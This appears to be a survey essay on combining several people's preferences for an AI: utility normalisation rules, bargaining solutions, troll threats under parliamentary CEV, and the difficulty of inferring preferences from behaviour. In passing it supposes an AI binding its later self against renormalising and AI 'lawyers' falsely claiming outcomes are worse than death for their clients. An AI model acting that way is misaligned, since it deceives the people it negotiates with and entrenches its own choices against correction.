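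With larger groups, the rule favours majorities twice, through their numbers and through the higher weight each member gets. Suppose nine people want one plan, one person wants another, and each gets utility 1 from the plan they want and 0 from the other. Random dictatorship gives each of the nine an expected 0.9, so their s is 0.1 and their weight is 10. The tenth person expects 0.1, so their s is 0.9 and their weight is about 1.11. The majority's plan therefore scores 90 and the other scores 1.11, a ratio of 81 to 1, although the majority is only nine times larger. Armstrong points out this double counting and says he isn't sure how serious it is. The fixes he considered all make the weights jump in some cases.

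The rule can also magnify trivial preferences. Suppose Carol joins Ann and Ben, and her utilities are 1 for A, 0.99 for B and 0 for C and D. She barely cares whether A or B wins. But the three people's favourites are A, B and A, so her expected loss from random dictatorship is only 1/300, which gives her a weight of 300. Her preference for A over B then counts for 3 units, as much as Ann's.

### Which options count

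Here are the results for all five rules, with and without plan D.

| Rule | Measure that the rule makes equal | Ann's weight ÷ Ben's | Winner | Ratio without D | Winner without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | Best minus worst | 1.00 | B | 1.00 | B |
| Variance | Standard deviation | 1.19 | A | 1.05 | B |
| Mean absolute difference | Average gap between two plans | 1.29 | A | 1.00 | B |
| Mean to maximum | Best minus average | 0.69 | B | 0.53 | B |
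| Random dictatorship | Best minus expected result of the draw | 1.11 | Tie | 1.11 | Tie |

Under variance normalisation, deleting plan D, which nobody wants, changes the choice from Ann's preferred plan to Ben's. The deletion raises Ann's standard deviation to 0.45 and lowers Ben's to 0.47, so the ratio of Ben's to Ann's falls below 10/9.

Range normalisation has this problem too. Suppose we add a plan E that is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Ben. Nobody would choose E, but adding it doubles Ben's range, which halves his weight, so A now wins. Ben loses influence because someone has found a way to hurt him, and Armstrong worries that counting a person's worst case in this way could invite extortion.

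Under some rules, listing copies of the same plan can also change which plan wins. Suppose the AI could carry out plan A in black ink or in blue, and lists these as separate plans. Under variance normalisation, this extra copy of A lowers the ratio from 1.19 to 1.03, so A loses. Under the mean-to-maximum rule, two extra copies raise the ratio from 0.69 to 1.38, so A wins instead of B. Range and random dictatorship give the same result however many copies we add.

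*Intertheoretic utility comparison* describes a related problem, in which irrelevant information changes people's weights. Suppose Ann only cares what the AI does if it rains, Ben only cares what it does if it stays dry, and rain and dry weather are equally likely. Their stakes are otherwise the same, so they have equal weights. Now suppose that on dry days the AI will also notice whether a distant star looks slightly red or slightly blue, and that the colours are equally likely. A policy must now specify a plan for each colour, and a random policy will often pick a good plan for one and a bad plan for the other, so Ben's utilities bunch closer to their average. His standard deviation falls by a factor of √2 and his weight rises by 41%, although nobody cares about the star. Range normalisation avoids this because Ben's best policy still does the best thing for both colours. Armstrong concludes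 that this crude rule has the best formal properties of those he compared, though he finds its reliance on the worst case hard to justify.

We could try to avoid disputes about the list of options by normalising afresh for each decision, using only the plans available at the time. Cotton-Barratt and colleagues show that this leads to cycles. Their example uses three moral theories, but three people with equal weights illustrate it as well:

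| Option | First person | Second person | Third person |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Y | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Z | 2 | 1 | 0 |

When utility functions are normalised afresh for each decision and there are only two options, each person has the same gap between them, so the decision becomes a majority vote. With three people, the AI could then choose Y over X, Z over Y and X over Z, each by two votes to one. Normalising afresh also treats every decision as equally important to everyone, even if a person cares more about one than another.

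Cotton-Barratt and colleagues therefore normalise over all the decisions that might arise. This requires a measure of how much each option counts. They propose the decision-maker's fundamental prior, which is the probability it assigned to facing each option before it had any evidence. Copies would then share the probability of the original instead of adding to it. But the prior can decide who wins. If A, B and C are equally likely, variance normalisation picks A when plan D has a probability above about 10%, and B when the probability is lower. It is hard to see why Ann and Ben should accept an outcome that depends on the probability of a plan neither of them wants.

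A commenter on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests scaling each utility function so that one extra dollar is worth the same to everyone, instead of using the list of options. This avoids scales based on far-fetched extremes, but gives an enormous weight to a person who hardly cares about money. The commenter suggests replacing the dollar with a small share of everything a person owns. The timing of the measurement also matters. Suppose each person's utility is the logarithm of the money the AI spends on them. If the AI cuts someone's share from $100 to $50 and then measures again, another dollar is worth twice as much to them, so their weight halves and the AI has reason to cut their share again.

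### The person who wants one thing

In 2025 Thomas Cederborg, a writer on AI alignment, raised an objection to variance normalisation that concerns people with very narrow wishes. Suppose there are n equally weighted options, and one man gives his favourite a utility of 1 and everything else 0. His average utility is 1/n, his variance is (1/n)(1 − 1/n), and his standard deviation is √(n − 1)/n. After normalisation, the gap between his favourite and everything else is

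n / √(n − 1),

or about √n. A person who gives half the options 1 and the rest 0 has a standard deviation of 1/2, so the gap for that person is 2.

Now suppose m people all like the same half of the options, and the man's favourite isn't in it. Choosing his favourite raises his utility by about √n and lowers their total utility by 2m. His favourite is therefore chosen once √n exceeds 2m, or n exceeds about 4m². His preference balances those of about ten opponents when there are 400 options, and about fifty when there are 10,000.

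If the options are policies, n grows very fast with the number of decisions. An AI that makes 68 yes-or-no decisions in a row has 2⁶⁸ possible policies, or about 3 × 10²⁰. This is more than 4m² for eight billion opponents, which is about 2.6 × 10²⁰, so one person who wanted exactly one sequence of 68 answers and cared about nothing else could outvote everyone else on Earth.

Nobody has preferences quite that odd, but ordinary ones cause the same problem. If a person cares about only one goal, and a share q of all policies would achieve it, the gap is 1/√(q(1 − q)), which is close to 1/√q when q is small. Few random policies would achieve most goals worth having, so ordinary people would get large gaps too. The largest gap would still go to the person whose goal random policies were least likely to achieve. If one policy in a million achieves Ann's goal and one in a billion achieves Ben's,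 Ben gets about 32 times Ann's weight.

A committee that makes thousands of small decisions can reasonably give a voter who cares about only one option a large say when that option is available. He has no stake in the other choices, so he would rarely use his influence, and the others would get their way the rest of the time. This reasoning fails for an AI that chooses one policy for everything, because every option is available at once and the others have no later decisions in which to make up their loss.

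Another reply is to change the measure over options. If the man's favourite has a measure of 1% however many other options there are, his gap is about 10, which is just enough to outvote five opponents whose liked options have a total measure of one half. The 1% then has to be justified, because the result depends heavily on it. A comment on *Intertheoretic utility comparison* suggests drawing a random person's favourite policy instead of a random policy, which is less arbitrary. If the m opponents name favourites from the half they like, the man gets what he wants with probability 1/(m + 1), and each opponent does with probability m/(m + 1). These probabilities give the same variance, so everyone has the same gap, and two opponents are enough to defeat him. The drawback is that each person's scale now depends on what everyone else wants and on which favourites they choose to name.

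Range normalisation is the simplest way to avoid the problem. It sets the gap between each person's best and worst options to 1, so two opponents can again outvote the man. But it brings back Sophie's problem, in which a view with only two categories outweighs one with many degrees. That seems the less serious problem for an AI that makes a single choice among a vast number of policies. Under range normalisation, one person can have too much influence in ordinary disputes, but can't override billions who prefer another policy as strongly as the scale allows.

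### Exaggeration

All these calculations assume that the AI knows people's true utilities. If it relies on what people report, they may have reasons to lie. *Intertheoretic utility comparison* states that no normalisation that satisfies the Pareto condition is immune to lying, unless it makes one person a dictator.

Under range normalisation, people do best by exaggerating their likes and dislikes. Ann's favourite plan loses to plan B by 1 to 1.1 because she admits that B is worth 0.1 to her. If she claims B is worth nothing, plans A, B and C tie at 1. A random draw between them would give her an expected utility of about 0.37, instead of the 0.1 she gets from B.

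Variance normalisation discourages that kind of exaggeration, because pushing every utility to 0 or 1 increases the variance and so shrinks the scale. But people can still gain by lying in a different way. With all four plans available, A wins if everyone is honest. Ben can make B win by reporting 0 for A, 1 for B and 0.5 for both C and D, although he likes C as much as B and has no use for D. This lowers the standard deviation of his reported utilities to 0.35, which widens his gap between A and B from 2 units to 2.83. If Ann does the same, reporting 1 for A, 0 for B and 0.5 for the others, all four plans tie, including D, which nobody wants.

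To do this, Ben has to know that A is the plan to beat. Armstrong reports that Cotton-Barratt showed that variance normalisation resists lying in some cases where people don't know what others want. Assuming such ignorance may be fair for a secret ballot among strangers, but it is less plausible for two people who share a house or for political groups that publish their demands.

Random dictatorship can't be manipulated if the AI carries out the result, since the person drawn can't do better than to name a true favourite. But people can manipulate it when it is used to normalise utilities. Ben likes B and C equally, so he can name either. If he names B, plans A and B tie. If he names C, Ann expects only 0.5 from the draw, her weight falls to equal Ben's, and B wins. Ben gains by naming the plan that is worse for Ann, even though he doesn't expect the AI to choose it. A commenter on *Best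 utility normalisation method to date?* warns that people might even sacrifice a little of their own utility to do this, or agree in pairs on which policy to name.

An AI that infers utilities from behaviour still has this problem, because people can change how they behave while it is watching. Errors in the inferred utilities also affect the scale, especially for rules that depend on a single best or worst policy. Even with perfect information about Ann, an AI couldn't check every policy to find her best and worst. But it could estimate the standard deviation of her utility from a random sample of policies, which is a practical advantage of variance normalisation.

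### Unlimited utilities and new information

Suppose Ann's utility is the number of people living good lives, and that number has no upper limit. The range of her utility is then infinite, and dividing by it would leave her with no influence. Brandl avoids this by assuming that everyone's utilities are bounded.

Variance can fail too, even when the average is finite. Suppose a plan drawn at random has a utility of 2 with probability 2/3, 4 with probability 2/9, 8 with probability 2/27, and so on. The average is 4, but the variance is infinite because the squared utilities quadruple at each step while the probabilities fall by only two-thirds. The average gap between two plans remains finite, so mean absolute difference would still work here. Capping Ann's utilities would make every rule usable, but it would also change her preferences, since she would no longer care about gains above the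 cap.

Large but finite stakes cause a different problem when the AI learns more. Suppose there is a 99% chance that the universe can support 10 people and a 1% chance that it can support 1,000. Ann wants as many people as possible. Ben wants something else, which is worth 1 to him in either case. Before the AI learns how many people the universe can support, Ann's best policy gives her an expected utility of 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 1,000 = 19.9, and her worst gives her 0. Range normalisation therefore divides her utilities by 19.9. If the universe turns out to be large, Ann has about 50 units at stake against Ben's 1, so the AI does almost everything her way. If it turns out to be small, she has only half a unit at stake, so the AI sides with Ben whenever their wishes conflict.

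The AI could normalise again after finding out, and give both people a stake of 1. But it would then abandon the policy it had judged best beforehand, and might even have wanted to prevent its later self from making the change. A commenter on *Best utility normalisation method to date?* raised a version of this problem in which total utilitarianism conflicts with other moral theories. Armstrong tentatively suggested normalising separately for each possible size of the universe from the start. He noted that dividing by a different number in each case gives different expected values from dividing by one number overall. The AI faces a similar choice when it is unsure what Ann wants, because it can normalise each hypothesis about her separately or normalise their average.

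Separate scales can lead the AI to act against a person's wishes for no one's benefit. Suppose one policy gives Ann all she wants only if the universe is large, and another does so only if it is small. Ben is indifferent between them. Success is worth 1,000 to Ann in a large universe, which has probability 0.01, and 10 in a small one, which has probability 0.99. She prefers the first policy because its expected value to her is 0.01 × 1,000 = 10, while the second's is 0.99 × 10 = 9.9. With separate scales, success counts as 1 unit in either universe, so the policies score 0.01 and 0.99, and the AI picks the second. This violates the stronger Pareto condition, because Ann prefers the first policy and Ben is indifferent.

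Another commenter, on *Intertheoretic utility comparison*, would rather put off the decision. The AI could give each set of values a share of the resources now and leave most of the negotiation between them until people understand the problem better.

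## Bargaining as an alternative to a common scale

People who negotiate usually ask how much better a deal would be for them than no deal, without comparing their utilities with each other's. Economists have devised rules that pick a result from those answers alone. A bargaining problem consists of everything the parties could agree on, including lotteries, and a disagreement point, which is the result if they don't agree. An AI could treat the people it serves as the parties and carry out the deal such a rule picks.

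### Two rules for dividing the gains

John Nash proposed the best-known rule in *The Bargaining Problem* (1950). Write dᵢ for person i's utility at the disagreement point. Among the policies that leave nobody below that point, the AI chooses the one with the highest product of gains:

(U₁(π) − d₁) × (U₂(π) − d₂) × … × (Uₙ(π) − dₙ)

This rule needs no common scale. If we add a constant to Ann's utilities, it cancels when we subtract d₁. If we multiply her utilities by ten, the product becomes ten times larger for every policy, so the rule still chooses the same policy.

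Suppose that if Ann and Ben don't agree, they get plan D, which is worth 0 to both. The only lotteries worth considering mix A and B. If the AI picks A with probability p, Ann's expected utility is 0.1 + 0.9p and Ben's is 1 − p. The product (0.1 + 0.9p)(1 − p) is highest at p = 4/9, so the AI picks A with probability 4/9 and B with probability 5/9. Ann's expected utility is then 0.5 and Ben's is about 0.56.

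Kalai and Smorodinsky (1975), in *Other Solutions to Nash's Bargaining Problem*, derived a different rule, which gives both people the same share of their best possible gain and makes that share as large as possible. A person's best possible gain is the most they could get above the disagreement point without pushing the other person below it. This is 1 for both Ann and Ben, so the AI sets 0.1 + 0.9p equal to 1 − p, which gives p = 9/19, or about 47%. Each can then expect about 0.53. Multiplying Ann's utilities by ten multiplies both her gain and her best possible gain by ten, so her share stays the same.

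Both rules can rank a lottery above either of the plans in it, which a weighted sum can never do, so they recommend Diamond's coin toss to decide who gets the single dose of medicine. Harsanyi's reply to Diamond also applies to them, because the AI would rather toss again once the coin has landed.

Nash showed that his rule is the only one that meets four conditions. Rachmilevitch explains in *Bridging the gap between the Nash and Kalai-Smorodinsky bargaining solutions* that the Kalai-Smorodinsky rule shares three of them. No other available result may be better for everyone, people in identical positions must get the same, and rescaling a utility function must not change the choice. Nash's fourth condition is that removing options the AI wouldn't have chosen must not change its choice. Economists call this independence of irrelevant alternatives, although it differs from Arrow's condition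 of the same name.

Kalai and Smorodinsky replace Nash's independence of irrelevant alternatives with monotonicity. If new options let Ben get at least as much as before at every level of utility for Ann, and Ann's best result stays the same, Ben must not end up worse off. Nash's rule violates this. Suppose Ann and Ben can choose Ann's favourite (worth 1 to her and 0 to him), Ben's favourite (worth 0 to her and 1 to him) or a compromise worth 0.75 to each, and they get nothing without a deal. Both rules pick the compromise. Now add an option worth 1 to Ann and 0.7 to Ben. Nash's rule switches to it, so Ben drops from 0.75 to 0.7 although his possibilities have improved. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule mixes the new option with Ben's favourite so that each person gets about 0.77.

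With more than two people, strictly equal shares can be wasteful. If Carol is just as happy with A as with B, limiting her to the same share as Ann and Ben would make her lose almost half of her best gain and help nobody. Imai (1983), in *Individual Monotonicity and Lexicographic Maxmin Solution*, avoids this waste by raising the smallest share as far as possible, then the next smallest, and so on, which gives Carol her full best gain.

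The two rules respond very differently to how many people support each plan. Suppose nine people want one plan, one person wants another, and everyone gets 1 from the plan they want and 0 from the other plan or from disagreement. Nash's rule gives the majority's plan a 90% chance. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives it 50%, and would still give it 50% if the majority were nine billion. This protects a lone dissenter but is hard to defend as a way to settle ordinary disputes.

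The results also depend on how many decisions the parties settle at once. In *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty*, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt (2019) give an example in which two moral theories disagree about two decisions, and each theory has most of its value at stake in a different one. If the theories bargain over each decision separately, Nash's rule selects a coin flip both times, and each theory's expected value is 0. If they bargain over both together, each gives way on the decision where it has less at stake, and each gets 9 out of a possible 10. This favours bargaining once over an AI's whole policy, although nobody could work through such a bargain in practice. The 2019 draft tentatively ranked bargaining below adding normalised values. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call the question open in the published version, *A Bargaining-Theoretic Approach to Moral Uncertainty*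 (2024).

### What happens without a deal

Suppose Ann walks past a dollar on the ground, and Ben later walks past another. If Ann leaves hers, Ben can take both. If the disagreement point is that both get nothing, Nash's rule gives them a dollar each. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule gives Ben $1.33 and Ann $0.67, because his best possible result is $2 and hers is $1. Ann loses a third of her dollar because Ben could have taken it if she had left it.

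Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, blames this odd result on the disagreement point, not the rule. Ann and Ben can each pick up a dollar without the other's consent, so the disagreement point should be a dollar each. That leaves nothing to bargain over, and both rules give them a dollar each.

The choice of disagreement point matters just as much for the four plans. The table includes plan E, which is worth 0 to Ann and −1 to Ben.

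| Disagreement point | Ann's utility | Ben's utility | Chance of A (Nash) | Chance of A (Kalai–Smorodinsky) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan C | 0 | 1 | 0% | 0% |
| Plan D | 0 | 0 | 44% | 47% |
| Random dictatorship, Ben names C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 47% | 47% |
| Random dictatorship, Ben names B | 0.55 | 0.5 | 50% | 50% |
| Plan E | 0 | −1 | 94% | 64% |

When Ben names B, random dictatorship is a fair coin toss between A and B. Nothing is better for both Ann and Ben, so both rules keep the toss. If Ben names C, he does slightly better because Ann has more to lose from disagreement.

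The choice of disagreement point can now decide who gets what, as the scale did before. Under range normalisation, adding plan E halved Ben's weight and gave Ann her favourite plan. Under Nash's rule, making E the disagreement point gives her that plan 94% of the time. Disagreement points are easier to argue about than units of utility because they describe something that could happen, but someone still has to choose one.

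Kosoy considers several candidates. A natural one is the best result each person could guarantee alone, whatever the others did. But if Ann can impose plan E, Ben can guarantee himself only −1, so she would benefit from being able to hurt him. Another is an equilibrium, a set of actions in which nobody could do better by changing only their own. This excludes threats that would leave the person who carried them out worse off, but many situations have several equilibria, and Kosoy doesn't know how to choose among them.

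Both candidates assume we know what each person could do without a deal. Two flatmates can act without their shared AI, but for an AI with many users it is unclear which actions to consider. Kosoy therefore suggests satisfying a randomly chosen participant or, if the problem is dividing resources, splitting them equally. In *Wheeling and dealing*, Plant (2022) makes a similar proposal for a person unsure which moral theory is right, in which each theory starts with resources in proportion to its probability. An equal split would protect Ben from plan E only if Ann couldn't use her half to hurt him.

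Greaves and Cotton-Barratt face the same difficulty, since there is no fact about what would happen if bargaining between moral theories failed. One of their suggestions is to discard any option that another option beats for one party and at least matches for the rest, then set the disagreement point at each party's worst result among the options left. For Ann and Ben, A and B are left, so the disagreement point is 0.1 for Ann and 0 for Ben, and both rules give an even toss. Plan E has no effect because nobody could seriously propose it. The method doesn't help if someone's sincere favourite is a plan that hurts everyone else.

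### A parliament of delegates

Yudkowsky's coherent extrapolated volition needed a way to let strong preferences outweigh weak ones, and Arbital points to Nick Bostrom's parliamentary model. In this model, a delegate can use most of its limited influence on the issue that matters most to the person it represents. Animal-rights activists, for example, wouldn't need to seize control of the AI to protect animals, because few other people would care much about harming animals.

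Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, developed the model for one person who is unsure which moral theory is right. Each theory gets delegates in proportion to its probability. The delegates bargain and vote believing that a lottery will decide the result, with each option's chance equal to its share of the votes, but the option with the most votes actually wins. The belief in a lottery gives even a 51% majority a reason to bargain, because the other 49% might win the draw. Choosing the option with the most votes ensures that one with hardly any support never wins.

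In the parliamentary version of coherent extrapolated volition, the delegates represent billions of extrapolated people and vote once on what kind of AI to build next. If the talks fail, each delegate expects a lottery over everyone's favourite options, so the disagreement point is random dictatorship.

Thomas Cederborg objects to this in *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*. He imagines a few fanatics who sincerely want the AI to punish everyone else as severely as possible. Their delegates will vote for the worst punishment the AI can devise unless the others offer them something better. The others believe that even a few votes might win, so most of them agree to a lesser punishment. That punishment could still be horrific if a clever AI can think of something far worse.

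Yudkowsky agreed in a note added to Arbital in 2023. In his example, 1% of people are trolls who would create Hell for everyone else, and Hell is 100 times as bad as Heaven is good. If ordinary people have a utility of 1 for Heaven, 0 for nothing and −100 for Hell, the lottery is worth 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01 to them. They would therefore rather give the trolls all the world's resources and get nothing than accept the lottery.

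They might not have to give up that much, because the outcome of a bargaining rule also depends on what the trolls gain. Suppose there are 99 ordinary people and one troll, and they can divide resources in any proportion. Each ordinary person's utility is the share that goes to Heaven. The troll's utility is the share the troll gets, and the troll values Hell as much as getting all the resources. This table gives the troll's share under each rule.

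| Disagreement point | Nash | Kalai–Smorodinsky |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing for anyone | 1% | 50% |
| Random dictatorship, Hell 100 times as bad as Heaven is good | 2% | 51% |
| Random dictatorship, Hell 10,000 times as bad | 100% | 99% |

Nash's rule works fairly well with Yudkowsky's numbers, but it gives the troll everything once Hell is bad enough. The Kalai–Smorodinsky rule does worse from the start because it ignores how many people are on each side. Neither rule limits how much the troll can gain by wishing for something worse, and a superintelligent AI could devise very bad outcomes. Yudkowsky concluded that this was more than enough reason not to start from random dictatorship. He added that anyone who couldn't reliably notice the problem, possibly including himself, wasn't reliably smart enough to implement coherent extrapolated volition.

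Forbidding bluffs wouldn't help, because the trolls and fanatics mean what they say. Removing the lottery would take away their power, but Cederborg points out that any solid majority could then do whatever it liked to everyone else. He proposes that the AI ignore any preference about a person unless it expresses concern for that person's well-being or the person agrees to let it count. The fanatics' delegates would then have nothing to threaten anyone with. Designers would still have to decide which preferences are about someone else, and what counts as concern, since many persecutors have believed they were saving souls.

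Kosoy suggests bargaining twice. In the first round, the AI changes each person's utility function so that it treats everyone else's experiences as already exactly what that person would like. A troll, who wants others to suffer, can't gain by hurting people in this round, because the changed function already counts them as suffering. The result becomes the disagreement point for a second round, which uses people's real utility functions. A critic replied that a troll might want to experience another person's suffering in every detail, which would make the victim's experience part of the troll's own. Kosoy is cautiously optimistic that a more rigorous version could exclude such cases.

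### Allowing only Pareto improvements

Another fix is to let the AI make only Pareto improvements, which are changes that make someone better off and nobody worse off. This also needs a starting point. Plans A, B and C are all Pareto improvements on plan D, but there are no Pareto improvements on a coin toss between A and B.

The rule doesn't stop the trolls if random dictatorship is the starting point. Giving them all the resources raises ordinary people's expected utility from −0.01 to 0 and makes the trolls much better off, so it counts as a Pareto improvement.

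If some people refuse to bargain, there may be no Pareto improvements. Cederborg imagines two men, Gregg and Jeff, who can't accept any AI that fails to punish heretics, even in return for more influence over the far future. Suppose each regards everyone but himself as a heretic. Any plan that makes someone else's life better is unacceptable to Gregg, and any plan that makes Gregg's life better is unacceptable to Jeff. Two such people among billions can therefore block every improvement. Even one person could do so if his preferences were the exact opposite of someone else's.

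A worse starting point for bargaining leaves more room for improvement. Kosoy has proposed using everyone's death as the starting point, on the assumption that this will happen if nobody builds an AI that does what people want. Almost any deal would then be an improvement for almost everyone. But a person who sincerely thought it better for humanity to die out could still block every deal, so Kosoy would filter out some extreme views. Critics replied that they knew of no principled way to decide whom to exclude. They also expected some of the most extreme moral views to come from intelligent people who had thought carefully, so a test of competence wouldn't remove those views.

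People could also pretend to hold such views. Kosoy suggests giving each user an AI lawyer that argues as well as possible on the user's behalf, to stop skilled negotiators from gaining an advantage. Another critic pointed out that the lawyers would have the same incentive to lie as their clients. A lawyer could claim that a tolerable outcome was worse than death for the client, to rule it out and get a better one. If enough lawyers did this, no acceptable deal would remain, and the AI would fall back on the disagreement point.

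## Why imperfect choices fit many utility functions

If people have reasons to lie about what they want, an AI could ignore what they say and watch what they do. Inverse reinforcement learning does this by inferring a reward function from someone's behaviour. Here a reward function gives a number to each step a person takes, and the utility of a course of action is the sum of those numbers, with later steps usually counting for less. Ng and Russell knew in 2000 that many reward functions can fit the same behaviour, as Skalse and Abate (2024) recount in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. Some differences between those functions are harmless, but others determine whether the AI favours Ann or Ben.

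### Perfectly rational choices

Suppose Ann and Ben never make mistakes. Offered the four plans, Ann picks A and Ben picks B. If each person's utilities run from 0 to 1, plan A's total is 1 plus Ben's utility for A, and plan B's total is 1 plus Ann's utility for B. The choice between A and B therefore depends on how much each person likes the other's favourite, which their picks don't show.

The AI would learn more from choices between gambles, which would leave only the zero and the unit of each person's utility function undetermined. But everyday behaviour rarely includes gambles suited to this purpose, and it takes place over many steps, which adds further ambiguity.

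For example, Ann can walk straight home or stop at a bakery on the way, and a reward one step later counts 90% as much to her. If we add 9 to her reward for entering the bakery and subtract 10 from her reward for walking home from it, the value of stopping changes by 9 − 0.9 × 10 = 0. She behaves exactly as before, so no record of her walks can tell us whether those numbers belong in her reward function. In general, we can pick any number Φ(s) for each situation s, and replace the reward R for moving from s to s′ with

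R + γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s),

where γ is the discount factor, 0.9 in this case. The bakery example sets Φ to 10 at the bakery and 0 elsewhere. Researchers call this change potential shaping, and Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that it never affects which policies are best. It adds the same constant to the value of every policy, so it also makes no difference when an AI adds Ann's utilities to Ben's.

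In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) studied which utility functions remain possible given various kinds of data, including when actions have uncertain results. Suppose Ann buys a raffle ticket that wins half the time. She may get a utility of 10 from winning and 0 from losing, for an average of 5, but the average is also 5 if she gets 0 from winning and 10 from losing. The difference doesn't matter while the odds stay at 50%. If the AI can rig the draw so that she always wins, though, doing so would raise her utility under the first function and lower it under the second. Skalse and colleagues prove that when the odds change in enough situations, the old behaviour puts almost no limits on which actions are best under the new odds according to the inferred function. An AI powerful enough to change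 people's circumstances would often face this problem.

People's beliefs create another ambiguity. Suppose carrying an umbrella lowers Ann's utility by 1 unit, and she carries it whenever she expects it to prevent a larger loss. If she thinks the chance of rain is 10%, getting wet must lower her utility by more than 10 units. If she thinks it is 50%, the loss only has to be above 2. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) asks whether behaviour can determine a person's rewards, beliefs and discount factor together. To answer this, economists often assume that people's beliefs are accurate, which the paper calls a strong assumption. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) adds that even when the beliefs and discount factor are known, no data, however rich, can rule out shaped versions of the rewards.

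### Planners and utility functions

Ann's behaviour depends on her planner as well as her utility function. The planner is the process, biases included, that turns what she wants into what she does. In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), Armstrong and Mindermann ask whether an AI can work out both her planner and her utility function from her behaviour. To make the task as easy as possible, they assume the AI knows exactly what she would do in every situation.

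Their first theorem is that any utility function can fit Ann's behaviour. For example, a utility function that values only plan D fits exactly when paired with a planner that ignores whatever utility function it receives and always outputs what Ann actually does. Conversely, for any planner capable of producing her behaviour, some utility function makes it do so. The AI therefore can't infer what she wants without assuming something about how she plans.

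Watching Ann in more situations doesn't help, because the AI already knows what she would do in all of them. The problem is therefore worse than for rational agents, where observing someone under enough different conditions can remove most of the ambiguity. Armstrong and Mindermann also apply a result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted rewards to show how large the AI's regret can be, meaning how far its policy falls short of the best one. Whatever policy the AI follows, some utility function consistent with Ann's behaviour gives it at least half of the largest possible regret.

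A natural reply is that a planner built to ignore its input is contrived, and that the AI should prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann test this with three readings of a person's behaviour that are absurd but simple:

1. The person perfectly maximises a utility function that gives 1 for doing whatever they in fact do and 0 for anything else.
2. The person perfectly minimises the opposite function, which gives −1 for doing what they in fact do and 0 for anything else.
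3. The person's planner ignores utility, and their utility function is 0 everywhere.

All three make the same correct predictions, but they differ in how they would guide an AI acting on the person's behalf. Under the first, the AI would repeat every choice the person would have made, mistakes included. Under the second, it would choose anything except what the person would have chosen, and under the third it would have no guidance.

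If Ann likes chocolate and plans well, her behaviour is equally well explained by her hating chocolate and reliably doing the worst thing for herself. An AI that accepted the second explanation would try to give her whatever she actually liked least.

The table below shows how these readings affect the AI's choice among the four plans when Ben has picked B. The AI adds the utilities it infers for Ben to Ann's true utilities, which are 1, 0.1, 0 and 0.

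| Reading of Ben | His utilities for A, B, C, D | Totals for A, B, C, D | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reading: likes B and C | 0, 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1.1, 1, 0 | B |
| Maximises "do what I did" | 0, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1.1, 0, 0 | B |
| Minimises the opposite | 0, −1, 0, 0 | 1, −0.9, 0, 0 | A |
| Ignores utility | 0, 0, 0, 0 | 1, 0.1, 0, 0 | A |
| True reading reversed | 0, −1, −1, 0 | 1, −0.9, −1, 0 | A |

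Range normalisation changes none of these results, since every reading that gives Ben any preferences already has a range of 1. Ben loses his say under three of the five readings, although all five fit his choice.

### Why simplicity doesn't settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann measure the complexity of a reading by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. We can reproduce Ann's behaviour from any reading that fits it by running the reading's planner on its utility function. A short piece of extra code can then turn the behaviour into any of the three absurd readings. If the simplest reading that fits takes 1,000,000 bits and the extra code takes 200, none of the absurd readings takes more than 1,000,200. Reversing a reading also takes little extra code, since the program only has to negate the planner and the utility function.

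This shows that the absurd readings can't be much more complex than the true one, but it doesn't show that they are simpler. Even a small difference in length matters, because a typical simplicity prior halves a reading's probability for every extra bit. If the true reading were 20 bits shorter than an absurd one, it would be about a million times as probable. Which reading is simpler also depends on the programming language, since someone could design one in which the true reading had a very short code.

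Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need a second claim. They conjecture that the true reading is considerably more complex than the absurd ones, partly because human biases are intricate. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much those people would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. But Ann's complete behaviour already shows how much irrelevant numbers sway her, so the absurd readings have to include that detail too.

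Their better argument is that Ann's behaviour doesn't show which of her habits are mistakes and which are tastes. People disagree about how to tell. Slovic and Tversky found in 1974 that people gave different answers about what was rational in a well-known puzzle about gambles, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument. In a 1984 study by Miller, American and Indian participants explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. A reading that separates Ann's mistakes from her tastes has to include answers to many such questions, and each answer makes it longer, so the conjecture is plausible. A proof would need a precise definition of a reasonable reading, but finding one would probably also solve the original problem.

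People routinely judge what others want and when others are being irrational, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions they didn't get from observation alone. They call these normative assumptions, and an AI would need some as well.

### Weak preferences or careless choices

Most work on inferring preferences avoids the theorem by assuming a particular planner. A popular one is Boltzmann-rational choice, in which people choose better options more often but not always. If Ann's favourite of two options is better by Δ, she picks it with probability

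P = 1 / (1 + e^(−βΔ)),

where β measures how reliably she chooses. At β = 0 she picks at random, and as β grows she approaches perfect reliability. Rearranging gives

βΔ = ln(P / (1 − P)).

We can measure the right-hand side by watching her choose. The left-hand side is a product, and we can't determine its factors however many choices between the two options we observe.

Suppose Ann picks her favourite 73% of the time and Ben picks his favourite 95% of the time. Then βΔ is ln(0.73/0.27) ≈ 0.99 for Ann and ln(0.95/0.05) ≈ 2.94 for Ben. The following three explanations fit these values equally well.

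| Assumption | Ann's Δ | Ben's Δ | Stronger preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both have β = 1 | 0.99 | 2.94 | Ben's |
| Ann has β = 1, Ben has β = 2.96 | 0.99 | 0.99 | Equal |
| Ann has β = 0.25, Ben has β = 1 | 3.98 | 2.94 | Ann's |

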